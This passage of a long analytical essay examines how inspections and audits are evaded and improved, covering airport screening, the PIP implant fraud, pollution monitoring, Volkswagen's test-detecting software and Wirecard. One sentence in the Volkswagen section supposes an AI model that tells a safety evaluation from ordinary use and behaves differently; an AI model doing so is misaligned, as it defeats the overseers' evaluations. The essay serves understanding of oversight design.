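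A deadline for fixing a weakness means little if the people who would fix it are not allowed to read the finding. DHS had a legitimate reason for secrecy, since publishing an unfixed weakness helps attackers, but withholding the finding from TSA, which ran the checkpoints, could only make the weakness last longer. In April 2026 Senator Tammy Duckworth, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that oversees aviation, demanded that TSA withdraw the shoes-on policy at once, WTOP News reported. If the inspector general is right, the old shoes-off rule had been making up for a limitation of the machines that passengers could not have known about, though the rule was easy to dismiss as theater because it was visible, tedious and a response to a single failed attack in 2001.

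### Deterrence and reassurance

Supporters of visible security can reply that a checkpoint that misses most test items may still deter attackers who don't know that it misses them. Suppose a group will attack only if it thinks the chance of detection is below 40%. The machines and uniforms lead it to guess 60%, so it gives up. If the true chance is 20%, the checkpoint has deterred an attack that it would probably have failed to detect.

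This kind of deterrence depends on attackers not knowing how often screeners miss weapons. If the group then reads in the news that testers got through four times out of five, it will lower its estimate of the chance of being caught to 20% and will no longer be deterred, although nothing at the checkpoint has changed. TSA would also find it hard to restore deterrence by improving. Although the bad results leaked, TSA could not publish better ones because they would be classified, and an attacker has no reason to believe a claim of improvement without figures. Publishing detection rates after a delay might solve this, but it could also reveal any year in which they were low.

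A checkpoint that misses most weapons can still partly deter a well-informed attacker. If each person has an independent 20% chance of being detected, a plot that needs four people to each pass a different checkpoint would get everyone through only about 41% of the time, and one arrest might expose the others. Real attackers may also be less skilled than the testers. But a deterred attacker may choose a target that has no checkpoint.

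Nobody can count the attacks that deterrence has prevented, but the leaks offer a crude test. If only a mistaken faith in the checkpoint had held attackers back, news of the 95% failure rate should have led to a run of attempts at American airports, and none followed. Lack of interest probably doesn't fully explain this, because the acting secretary of homeland security still described aviation as a primary terrorist target in November 2017. Intelligence work may have been the main deterrent, or even a low chance of detection may have put people off. The episode is at least weak evidence that safety did not depend on keeping the failure rate secret.

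Schneier himself gave the other defence, that reassurance has value when people are more afraid than they need to be. He describes a maternity ward where newborns wore electronic ankle tags that set off an alarm at the door. Strangers had abducted about 233 babies in the United States over 22 years, or roughly one in 375,000 births, so the tags could have prevented few abductions. But they let mothers relax when a doctor took the baby away for a test. By the same reasoning, he thought that posting troops with empty guns in airports after the 2001 attacks was probably right. It may even have saved lives if it persuaded some people to fly instead of drive, since driving is more dangerous over the same distance.

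The argument holds only while fear exceeds risk, and judging that requires knowing the risk. Hospitals can count abductions, but terrorist attacks on aircraft are too rare and too varied for last year's number to be much of a guide to next year's, and passengers cannot look up the detection rate. Schneier accepts that politicians and companies usually use security theater to avoid the hard work of making people safer, and he thinks it is a bad trade-off most of the time. A leak can also undermine reassurance as easily as it can undermine deterrence. Passengers in early 2015 were probably right to feel safe because hardly anybody was trying to bring a bomb aboard, but any who trusted screeners to catch one were badly mistaken if ABC's figure was close to the truth.

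## PIP breast implants and inspections announced in advance

A factory that makes medical implants can't be tested covertly, as an airport checkpoint can with a fake bomb, so inspectors have to visit it, usually by appointment. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which Jean-Claude Mas founded in 1991 on the French Mediterranean coast, filled breast implants with silicone not intended for medical use and kept its European certificate for more than twelve years. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015).

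### What the certifier checked

A company needs a CE mark on a medical device before selling it in the European Union. For riskier devices, the manufacturer has to hire a *notified body*, a certifier approved by a national authority. PIP could choose any notified body in Europe and chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company.

TÜV could do its two tasks without cutting open an implant. It reviewed the design dossier, which specified a filling gel made by Nusil, a supplier of medical silicone. It also audited PIP's quality system, the procedures that were supposed to ensure that every implant matched the dossier.

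Afssaps' *Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities* (2012) lists 13 visits by TÜV between October 1996 and January 2010. Afssaps, the French agency that regulated health products, compiled the list from its own files at the health minister's request. The first visit was preliminary, and the other 12 ended in TÜV's approval. TÜV again found the quality system compliant during the last visit, on 25–27 January 2010, seven weeks before French inspectors discovered the fraud.

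PIP did use some Nusil gel. Mas told the inspectors that it went into a few models, while the ordinary smooth and textured implants contained the company's own mixture. An auditor who asked to see Nusil gel could therefore have seen some. The production records listed Nusil gel for implants that did not contain it, and the home-made gel had almost no paperwork. One employee told Afssaps that PIP had no written procedure for making the home-made gel, and described from memory how he used to make it.

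TÜV announced its visits in advance, and Mas later admitted to the police that he had ordered staff to hide the unapproved gel from its auditors. Staff removed the containers of industrial silicone and the documents that mentioned them. An audit of a quality system mostly compares one set of documents with another, so a company that controls both sets and knows the audit date is unlikely to be caught.

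TÜV sent its audit reports to PIP. It had to tell the German authority which certificates it had issued or withdrawn, but the European rules did not require it to share those reports.

### Two French inspections

Afssaps had inspected the factory itself in June 2001 and also missed the fraud. Its inspectors noticed that in one batch PIP had mixed the two components of the Nusil gel in a ratio of 2.7 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. PIP blamed a weighing error and withdrew the batch. The inspectors did not identify any other gel, and in December the agency recorded all its findings as resolved.

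PIP's letters from 2001 were incomplete. In September the company described its position in the United States to the agency but left out an American inspection in 2000 and the warning letter that followed.

Afssaps did not return for almost nine years. It had five to nine full-time medical device inspectors for several thousand manufacturers and distributors. The agency says that neither TÜV nor its own incident reports gave the inspection unit a reason to go back.

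The agency's reasons to inspect emerged slowly, mostly from surgeons. One in Marseille emailed the agency about failing implants in November 2008, wrote again by recorded letter in October 2009 and got an answer in March 2010. In November 2009 an expert forwarded photographs of raw-material containers that did not come from Nusil, one of which had PIP's address on the label. The agency summoned PIP in December, and the company replied that its implants ruptured no more often than its competitors'. In January, when PIP described its suppliers, it named only Nusil. In February officials found that parts of PIP's documents did not match and decided to inspect.

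Even then the agency gave PIP five days' notice, because its inspection unit did not suspect fraud. On 15 March 2010, the day before the visit, the inspector received a photograph of containers of the industrial material. He and a colleague found the fraud on the second day. *The great French breast implant scandal* (Sage, Huet and Rosnoblet, 2012) reports that the inspectors came across six discarded plastic containers of Silopren, a liquid silicone for industrial use. They stayed an extra day, blocked the sale of every implant on the site and took sealed samples to the agency's laboratories. France suspended sales on 29 March, and PIP had lost all its certificates by 6 April.

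An announced inspection uncovered what thirteen visits by TÜV had not. The French inspectors had a photograph of what to look for. They could also pick their own samples, which Afssaps says notified bodies did not do. This complicates the usual lesson of the case, that the visits should have been unannounced. A surprise visit would have made the containers harder to hide, but an auditor who spent the day reading files could still have missed them.

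The PIP incident reports show that complaints may not reveal a bad manufacturer. By the end of 2009, doctors had reported 78 ruptures among about 73,000 PIP silicone implants, a rate of 0.11%, compared with 0.12% for one competitor. PIP's own reports brought the total to 448, or 0.61%, but the agency attributed the difference to over-reporting by PIP because doctors were not reporting anything similar. After the ban, the agency received reports of another 109 ruptures that had happened before it. By mid-January 2012, the rate based on doctors' reports had reached 1.03%. Publicity and the age of the implants explain some of that rise, but most of the evidence available in 2009 had apparently never reached the agency.

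### Who was liable

A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013, but PIP was bankrupt, so many of the women sued TÜV instead. TÜV argued that PIP had deceived it as well.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000. According to Brick Court Chambers, a set of barristers in London, she argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown TÜV that the company was not using the approved silicone. Checking those records would in effect have been a material balance, the method the IAEA used on South Africa's uranium. A company that put Nusil gel in only some of its implants must have bought less of it than its sales required.

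The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the 1993 directive on medical devices required of a notified body. On 16 February 2017 the court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look through a manufacturer's business records. But if the body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

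This may well be the right reading of the directive, which did not require certifiers to look for fraud. But it is nearly circular as a rule for catching fraud, because a certifier does not have to investigate until it has evidence, and evidence of a hidden gel turns up mainly through investigation. TÜV could go on approving PIP in good faith because there was nothing wrong with what it was required to check.

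The Court left it to national law to decide when a certifier must pay compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, six distributors and about 1,700 women won at first instance in Toulon in 2013, but an appeal court overturned that judgment in July 2015. France's highest civil court set the appeal ruling aside in October 2018, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV had been negligent. By then more than eleven years had passed since the inspectors found the containers, and such a long delay weakens the incentive that liability gives certifiers to stay alert.

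### The move to unannounced audits

The EU changed its inspection rules before the PIP court cases had ended. In 2013 the European Commission observed that notified bodies were interpreting the existing provisions differently, and it set benchmarks for assessments and unannounced audits. It recommended an unannounced audit at least once every three years. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, made these audits compulsory but reduced the minimum to one every five years. The notified body must choose the time at random and keep it secret. It must also test a sample of devices from the factory or the market.

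For class III devices, the highest-risk class, which includes breast implants, the regulation added the check Schmitt had wanted. The notified body must compare the quantities of materials the manufacturer has made or bought with the number of finished devices.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen several of these requirements as part of a plan to simplify the regulation. Its *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would make the following changes.

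| | Regulation of 2017 | Proposal of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | Random, at least once every five years | Only if safety data raise concerns or an authority asks; short notice also allowed |
| Product tests at a surprise audit | Required | Optional |
| Ordinary surveillance audits | At least every 12 months | Every 24 months if earlier results justify it and safety data raise no concern |
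| Materials compared with finished devices | Class III | Class III, except devices with well-established technology |

MedTech Europe (2026), an industry association, supports concentrating audits on manufacturers with poor records or worrying safety data. It argues that routine sampling and fixed renewal dates take up capacity that notified bodies could use to investigate real warning signs. This is reasonable if a good record is evidence of compliance, but PIP had twelve favourable audits in a row and a reported rupture rate close to its competitors'. It could have qualified for an audit every other year, and until 2009 a notified body would have had little reason to arrive unannounced.

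The proposal would also bring the law on surprise audits close to the *Schmitt* ruling, under which the duty to investigate begins when there is evidence of a problem. However, the proposal keeps the comparison of materials with finished devices for most of class III, though only "where appropriate". This check was probably the most likely to catch PIP, since it does not depend on surprise. To pass it, PIP would have had to forge invoices that Nusil could contradict.

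The European Parliament has so far concentrated on other parts of the plan. The Commission wants to delete manufacturers' duty to hold enough financial cover for their liability, but a July 2026 draft report by Parliament's lead negotiator would restore it, according to Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026). The PIP case suggests why this duty matters, since patients can sue only the certifier when the manufacturer is bankrupt.

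The Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. It wants notified bodies to rely more on earlier assessments and audits, including those from other member states. That would reduce duplicated work but also spread the effect of a mistaken approval. The full Parliament expected to vote between 14 and 17 December, and must then negotiate with the member states' governments. Until they agree, the law still requires a surprise audit every five years.

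### How conduct changes under observation

PIP is a single case of deliberate fraud, so it does not show how much ordinary organisations change their conduct when they are being watched. Researchers have measured the change in settings where they had data from both watched and unwatched periods.

To save money, many official monitors of particle pollution in the United States take a sample only once every six days, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used data from a satellite that passes over every day to compare airborne particles on monitored and unmonitored days between 2001 and 2013. On a six-day schedule, monitoring falls equally often on each day of the week, so weekly patterns of traffic and work could not produce a difference. The weather does not follow a six-day cycle either.

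Particle levels around these monitors were 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap was larger in areas at risk of breaching the federal standard. Local governments were also more likely to issue air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that some of them were helping to coordinate the reductions.

An average of 1.6% is small, but it may combine many places that did nothing with a few that did a lot. The satellite data cannot be used to tell which factories or drivers were responsible, or whether anybody broke a rule, since a city may lawfully ask residents to drive less on a smoggy day, even if it asks more often when the monitor is running. A satellite also measures particles through the whole depth of the atmosphere at one time of day, which is only a rough guide to what people breathe at street level.

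Karplus and Wu (2023), in *Dynamic responses of SO2 pollution to China's environmental inspections*, studied a much more forceful kind of observation. From 2016, China's central government sent inspection teams to the provinces for about a month at a time. The teams invited complaints from the public and could have local officials disciplined. Karplus and Wu found that sulphur dioxide pollution, which comes largely from burning coal, fell while the teams were there and rebounded after they left.

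The rebound indicates that the provinces could have kept pollution lower but did not without the teams. The campaign still had value, because people breathed cleaner air for a month. The study is not evidence of how factories would respond to routine inspectors, who are not sent from the capital and cannot end careers. Nor does it show whether permanent pressure would work, since officials and factory managers may tolerate a month of disruption but resist or evade several years of it. A fall in sulphur dioxide is also weak evidence about pollutants that the inspectors could not see or measure as easily.

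In both countries the people under observation knew the dates or could see the inspectors coming. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined visits that began without warning. The Joint Commission, the main body that accredits American hospitals, sends surveyors for several days about every 18 to 36 months. The study covered 1,984 hospitals surveyed between 2008 and 2012. It compared older patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme, who were admitted during a survey week with those admitted in the three weeks before or after it.

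Of the 244,787 patients admitted in survey weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the 1,462,339 admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. In major teaching hospitals, the gap was 0.38 points. The researchers also reassigned the survey dates at random 1,000 times, and the real fall in deaths was larger than 99.5% of the falls with random dates.

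The visits were unannounced, but once the surveyors arrived, every nurse and doctor could see them and could behave differently for the rest of the week. A hospital cannot easily fake a patient's survival, so the difference seems to have come from better care, not just better paperwork.

It is not known what the staff did differently. Admissions, length of stay and several measures of patient safety showed no significant change. The researchers suggested that staff may have been more attentive, but their data came from insurance records, which don't measure attentiveness. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.22 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. The study also doesn't show whether hospitals could sustain the improvement all year, or whether staff would get used to the surveyors and stop reacting.

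These studies measure averages over large populations, most of whom did not intend to cheat. A company determined to cheat may change its conduct far more around a visit, as PIP did, so the choice of dates matters a great deal for such a company.

### Published and secret schedules

Suppose an auditor makes four visits a year, each in a different month. The auditee breaks the rules in three months and complies in the other nine. If the auditor publishes the schedule, the auditee picks three of the eight months without a visit, and the auditor never finds a violation.

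Now suppose the auditor draws the four months at random and keeps them secret. The first bad month escapes a visit with a probability of 8/12. If it does, seven of the remaining eleven months are free of visits, so the second escapes with a probability of 7/11, and the third with 6/10:

8/12 × 7/11 × 6/10 ≈ 0.255

The chance of catching at least one bad month is therefore about 75%, with the same number of visits. This assumes that an auditor who arrives in a bad month always notices. The last column of the table gives the chance if the auditor notices only half the time.

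| Visits a year | Published dates | Secret random dates | Secret dates, auditor notices half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 25% | 13% |
| 2 | 0% | 45% | 24% |
| 4 | 0% | 75% | 43% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 59% |

Four thorough visits work better than six careless ones. Keeping the dates secret is cheaper than adding visits or making them more thorough, because drawing dates at random costs almost nothing.

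If an auditee knows there will be exactly four visits a year, it can still wait for the fourth and then break the rules safely for the rest of the year, which is 1.6 months on average. One remedy is for the auditor to decide each month separately, with a one-in-three chance of a visit. Visits still average four a year, but the auditee can't use past visits to predict future ones. The chance of catching at least one of three bad months falls only slightly, to about 70%. Auditees can also learn other things from repeated audits, which simulations of an AI audit can explore.

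The EU's legal minimum of one surprise audit every five years looks weak against a manufacturer that cheats only part of the time. If it cheats in three months of every year, the surprise audit has only a 25% chance of falling in one of those months, and the annual audits do not help if the manufacturer knows their dates. PIP, however, used the unapproved gel all year, so a surprise visit would have helped only by leaving it no time to hide the containers.

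A random date also has to stay secret, which is difficult when the auditor needs a visa. The application usually requires a letter of invitation from the company, and asking for one reveals that a visit is planned. The Commission's 2013 recommendation therefore advised notified bodies to obtain the invitation in advance, as part of the contract, with the date of the visit left blank.

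## Volkswagen's diesel software and emissions tests on the road

From model year 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected when an official emissions test was being run. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and weakened them on the road. Keeping an inspection date secret helps only if the auditee has to prepare manually, and Volkswagen had automated the preparation. A regulator could therefore have chosen the car and the day at random and still recorded a pass.

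### A test with a public script

A new car model needs government approval, which depends on a laboratory test. The car is driven in place on a set of rollers called a dynamometer. A driver matches the car's speed to a trace on a screen while instruments analyse the exhaust. The main American test, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 km at an average of 34 km/h, according to *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014).

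Regulators fix the driving pattern for emissions tests so that every car is measured against the limit, set in grams per kilometre, under the same conditions. This matters because diesel engines produce more nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help to form smog, when driven uphill or accelerated hard. But the test pattern is public, and a car on rollers behaves differently from one on the road. For example, its front wheels may be turning at 90 km/h although nobody has touched the steering wheel for ten minutes.

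The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described the software in a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. It used signals including steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. When these matched the official test, the software selected what Volkswagen called the "dyno calibration", which met the limits. Otherwise it selected a "road calibration" that made the NOx controls less effective. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the standard. Any product that combines sensors with software could do something similar, as could an AI model that can tell a safety evaluation from ordinary use.

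A car with this software passed the laboratory test about as reliably as a compliant car, so the regulator could hardly use the test to tell them apart. According to the Justice Department, James Liang, one of the engineers, later said that he and his colleagues began designing the engine in about 2006, realised that it could not meet the stricter American standards, and decided to use the software to cheat on the test.

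The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, explains that American rules allow a component such as the engine computer to adjust the emission controls in response to temperature, speed, gear or almost any other measurement (ICCT, 2016). The component becomes a *defeat device* if it weakens the controls in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet, unless an exception applies, such as protecting the engine from damage.

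### Three cars in California

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had found that diesel cars emitted, on average, four to seven times the permitted NOx on its test routes. The ICCT hired a team at West Virginia University to find out how diesels performed in the United States. The team proposed a budget of about $194,000, with several options, and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

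The researchers rented two cars and got a third from a private owner, so the manufacturers had no chance to prepare them. The cars, which their report calls A, B and C, were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The Jetta had a trap that stored NOx and had to be cleaned with regular bursts of extra fuel. The other two injected urea into the exhaust to break down the NOx. None of the cars showed a fault code.

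The team put a portable emissions measurement system in each car. The system consisted of a gas analyser, a flow meter on the exhaust pipe and bottles of calibration gas, and with two people on board it added about 300 kg to each Volkswagen. The researchers checked the system by running it alongside the laboratory instruments of California's regulator. Its NOx readings for the Passat were 5% lower than the laboratory's on one test cycle and 19% lower on another, but the car was emitting so little that the larger difference was only 3 milligrams per kilometre.

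They then drove five routes in California. The table compares average NOx emissions with the American limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| NOx as a multiple of the limit | Jetta | Passat | X5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, Los Angeles | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| City streets, Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 35 | 16 | 10 |
| City streets, San Diego | 34 | 16 | – |
| City streets, San Francisco | – | 19 | 1.2 |
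| FTP-75 in the laboratory | 0.5 | 0.4 | – |

Thompson and colleagues summarised NOx emissions on the road as 15 to 35 times the limit for the Jetta and 5 to 20 times for the Passat. The Los Angeles city route is especially informative because it follows, with minor changes, the streets officials used to develop the FTP. On that route, the Jetta emitted 45 times as much NOx per kilometre as in the laboratory, and the Passat about 50 times as much. Traffic was slower and the cars were heavier than in the test, but the engines started warm, which should have reduced emissions. An unrealistic test cycle could hardly explain a gap of that size.

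On a drive of nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle, the Passat averaged six times the limit, but it stayed below the limit on flat stretches in cruise control. The researchers suggested that the car's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might be saving urea so that owners could refill the tank less often. They did not allege cheating, and they warned against generalizing from three cars.

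### From a discrepancy to an admission

The United States had a stronger formal enforcement system than the European Union, but its checks also took place on dynamometers. According to a comparison by ICCT (2015), EPA repeated tests on about 15% of vehicles, and the American system also included about 2,000 tests of cars that had already covered 16,000 or 80,000 km. In the European Union, only some member states checked cars in use, and a bad result had no legal consequences. Extra tests help when their errors are independent, but the software could make all the American tests wrong in the same way. Regulators required on-road tests for heavy trucks, whose makers had paid a large settlement over similar software in 1998, but not for cars.

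After the study came out in May 2014, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) and EPA asked Volkswagen to explain the results. The company blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions, and in December it recalled the cars for a software update. CARB tested updated cars and found little improvement.

The update was also meant to help cars recognise tests more reliably, according to the US criminal charges as reported by DieselNet, a news site on engine emissions. Parts had begun to fail in some cars around 2012, and engineers suspected the strain of driving in "dyno mode". They changed the software so that a car would start in road mode and use the steering wheel's angle to detect a test. Volkswagen told regulators and customers that the update would improve emissions and durability.

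CARB widened its tests, and none of Volkswagen's explanations fitted the results. The two agencies then made it clear that they would not approve the company's 2016 diesels until it explained the results. On 3 September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to both agencies that it had installed a defeat device, as CARB (2015) recalled in a letter to the company. Volkswagen admitted this only when the regulators withheld an approval it needed, sixteen months after the road measurements had revealed the problem.

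The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reports that a week after the notice, EPA told all manufacturers it was adding tests designed to look for defeat devices. EPA did not say what the tests would be. CARB ran its own non-standard driving cycles on an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg and found the same type of device. Both cars had larger 3.0-litre engines, which Volkswagen's admission had not covered. EPA's notice about these engines described software that began to change modes one second after the initial phases of the standard test, so a tester could have detected the change by continuing to drive past that point.

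### Fines and prison sentences

In June 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle claims over its 2.0-litre cars, according to EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations*. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice, and pay a further $4.3 billion, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The scheme covered about 590,000 cars in the United States, so the two agreements cost up to $32,000 a car. Ara's *Four former Volkswagen executives sentenced in Germany for Dieselgate* (2025) puts the scandal's total cost to the company at more than $33 billion.

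If cheating saved $500 per car (an invented figure), a $32,000 penalty per car would have made it unprofitable if the chance of detection was above about 1.6%. Either the people responsible thought the chance was lower than that, or they did not expect such large penalties. Both are plausible, because no American regulator was testing diesel cars on the road, and earlier penalties for defeat devices had been much smaller.

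American courts sent two employees to prison in 2017, Liang for 40 months and Oliver Schmidt, who had dealt with the regulators, for seven years. German courts took much longer. On 26 May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud, as Connor (2025) reported in *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*. Jens Hadler, who led diesel development from 2007 to 2011, received four and a half years, and Hanno Jelden, the head of drivetrain electronics, two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences of 15 and 10 months, according to Euronews (2025).

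The case covered millions of cars and €2.1 billion in losses to drivers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). The trial of Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive until 2015, opened in September 2024, but the court halted it within weeks because of his health. Hadler was sentenced fourteen years after he stopped running diesel development, and a penalty that late is a weak deterrent.

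### Europe moves the test outdoors

Europe had far more diesel cars than the United States, and its regulators knew about the gap between laboratory and road emissions before the scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 modern diesels and found that they emitted on average about seven times the European limit. Most of the data on European cars came from members of a working group that was already helping the Commission design a better test.

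The group had considered two main options: randomly generated driving cycles in the laboratory, and trips on public roads with portable equipment. A random cycle would defeat software that relies on a known script, but software could still detect a laboratory test from the motionless steering wheel. The EU chose road trips, which remove that clue as well. The Real Driving Emissions test became binding for new car models in September 2017. It lasts 90 to 120 minutes, split roughly equally between urban, rural and motorway driving. Manufacturers still have to pass the laboratory test.

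The road limit is the laboratory limit multiplied by a *conformity factor*, which sets how far road emissions may exceed the laboratory limit. For a diesel car, the laboratory limit for NOx is 80 milligrams per kilometre.

| New models from | All new cars from | Conformity factor | Permitted on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | September 2019 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2020 | January 2021 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
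| September 2023 | September 2024 | 1.10 | 88 mg/km |

Suppose a diesel car emits 10.4 grams of NOx on an 80 km test trip. That is 130 mg/km, or 1.63 times the laboratory limit. The same car would have passed under the first factor but fails under the other two.

The factor of 2.1 mainly gave manufacturers time to redesign their cars. The later factors are supposed to allow only for errors in the portable equipment, so a factor of 1.43 adds a 43% margin for error to the limit. That margin, 34 mg/km, was generous compared with the 2 or 3 mg/km difference between portable and laboratory readings in the West Virginia tests. But those tests compared the readings for only one car on two cycles, and a legal margin has to cover instruments that drift on long, cold or bumpy trips. A stronger objection is that the margin always favours the manufacturer, even though instruments can read too low as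 well as too high.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in court. In 2018 the EU's General Court agreed with them that the Commission had in effect raised a limit that only the legislature could change. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in January 2022 because the cities had no standing to sue, and it did not rule on whether the factors were lawful. The Commission cut the factor to 1.10 in 2023.

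A manufacturer can still supply a carefully prepared car for a road test before approval. The EU therefore added checks on cars in use that are between about six months and five years old. The manufacturer and the authority that approved the model must both carry out these checks, and accredited independent laboratories may also do so. Owners' cars, like those in the West Virginia study, are harder to prepare for a test.

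Market surveillance adds a check on the approval authorities. A carmaker can choose which country's authority approves its models, much as PIP chose its certifier, and before 2020 other countries could do little about a lax decision. Since September 2020 every member state has had to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 it registered the year before, and a fifth of those checks must cover emissions. A country with 2.8 million registrations must make 70 checks, 14 of them for emissions. These numbers are small, but the Commission can also test cars itself, order recalls and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

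### Cleaner diesels and the limits of the new test

NOx emissions from new diesels fell. The best evidence comes from roadside sensors, which shine a beam through the exhaust of each passing car and match the reading to its number plate. Surveys in several European cities recorded much lower emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from earlier ones. Neither the driver nor the manufacturer can prepare for such a measurement. However, each reading takes less than a second, usually with a warm engine, and the newest cars have had the least time to wear out. Lawsuits and bad publicity also pushed manufacturers to cut emissions, so the road test probably wasn't the only cause of the fall.

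A trip counts in the new test only if temperature, altitude, climbing and acceleration stay within set ranges, and a manufacturer can tune a car to those ranges. The hill route in the West Virginia study would be invalid in Europe because it rose to about 1,320 metres, above the maximum of 1,300, and climbed too steeply for its length. This was the only route on which the BMW X5 greatly exceeded the American limit. Regulators need to set some ranges because no engine can be equally clean in all conditions, but they get little information about emissions outside them.

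Carbon dioxide emissions can be higher on the road than in the laboratory when there is no road limit. The EU regulates them by laboratory results. Using data from fuel meters built into cars, the Commission reported in 2024 that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more on the road than in the official test. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times as much as in the test.

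### Why the laboratory and the road disagree

The official procedure assumed that owners of hybrids would charge their cars and drive on electricity far more often than they did, so the hybrid figures do not mean that anyone had tampered with a test. An *unrepresentative test* like this one would give misleading results even if every manufacturer behaved properly. It can be detected by studying how people use the product. If the test is at fault, most manufacturers' products will show a similar gap between test results and actual use, and punishing one manufacturer will not close it.

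*Legal optimisation* means designing a product to do well under test conditions using methods the rules permit. Under the older European procedure, for example, a manufacturer could submit a test car with low-resistance tyres and a fully charged battery. A car that cuts back its NOx controls in cold weather may be another example if the engine really needs protection. An auditor can look for optimisation by varying a condition that has a physical effect, such as temperature, and checking whether emissions jump just outside the range the test covers.

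Volkswagen committed fraud by using software that recognised the emissions test and then lying about it. An auditor can expose such software by keeping speed and load the same while changing something that should not affect a clean engine, such as the steering wheel angle or the order of the test phases. If emissions rise, the software is probably reacting to the test. A suspicious result still needs an explanation from the manufacturer or an examination of the code, because reordering the test can also affect emissions by changing the catalyst's temperature.

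Courts disagree about how far carmakers may optimise for the test. On 10 July 2026 the High Court in London ruled on 20 sample cars from Mercedes, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën, in a case that combines about 1.6 million claims against most of the world's major carmakers. The claimants argued that emissions should barely differ inside and outside the test. According to Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026), the court instead required proof of an intentional or impermissible purpose of making the car behave differently when it detects the test. It found prohibited devices in some Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën vehicles and none in the sampled Fords, Renaults and Nissans. Appeals are likely, and the court left damages to a later trial.

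The EU's Court of Justice has taken a broader view of defeat devices. In 2022 it held that software that fully cleaned the exhaust only between 15°C and 33°C was a defeat device, because much of Europe is often colder than that. The court considered how the car performs in normal use, so it did not need proof that engineers had the emissions test in mind.

A regulator with a road limit can often avoid the dispute over intent. A car that emits 130 mg/km now fails whether its engineers cheated, tuned it to the test or overlooked how people drive. The regulator can order a repair based on the measurement and leave intent to the prosecutors, who needed almost four years of trial in Braunschweig to settle it.

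## Wirecard's missing cash and the checking of evidence at its source

Testers exposed Volkswagen's software by measuring exhaust on the road instead of in the laboratory. An auditor cannot measure a bank balance this way, because the balance is only an entry in the bank's records. The auditor learns of it from a document, which somebody can forge. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it claimed to hold in Asia probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about ten years.

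### Asking the bank directly

Auditors' standard defence against forged bank statements is *external confirmation*. The auditor decides what to ask, finds the bank's address without the client's help, sends the request and receives the reply directly from the bank. The client usually has to authorise the bank to answer, but it should never handle the request or the reply, because a reply that passes through the client is hardly more reliable than a statement the client printed itself. The auditor then compares the reply with the client's books and follows up if they differ or the bank doesn't reply.

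Suppose that 5% of companies claiming to have money in a remote account are lying (all figures in this example are invented). An honest company can always produce a bank statement, and a liar can forge a convincing one 80% of the time. An auditor who has seen the statement should still put the chance of a lie at about 4%. A letter and a screenshot add almost nothing if the same people could have forged all three. But if a liar could arrange a false reply from the bank only 5% of the time, a direct confirmation would reduce the chance of a lie from 5% to about 0.3%.

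### The trustee accounts

Wirecard processed card payments for shops and websites. Where it had no licence, it claimed to work through three partner firms, Al Alam in Dubai, Senjo in Singapore and PayEasy in the Philippines. The partners supposedly paid Wirecard's share of the income into accounts run by a trustee, as security in case customers demanded refunds. This gave Wirecard a plausible reason for not having ordinary bank statements in its own name.

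Until late 2019 the money was supposedly at OCBC, a large bank in Singapore. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY, in its audits for 2016, 2017 and 2018, had not asked OCBC directly about the balances and had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. EY approved the accounts in all three years. A new trustee then took over, and the money supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands.

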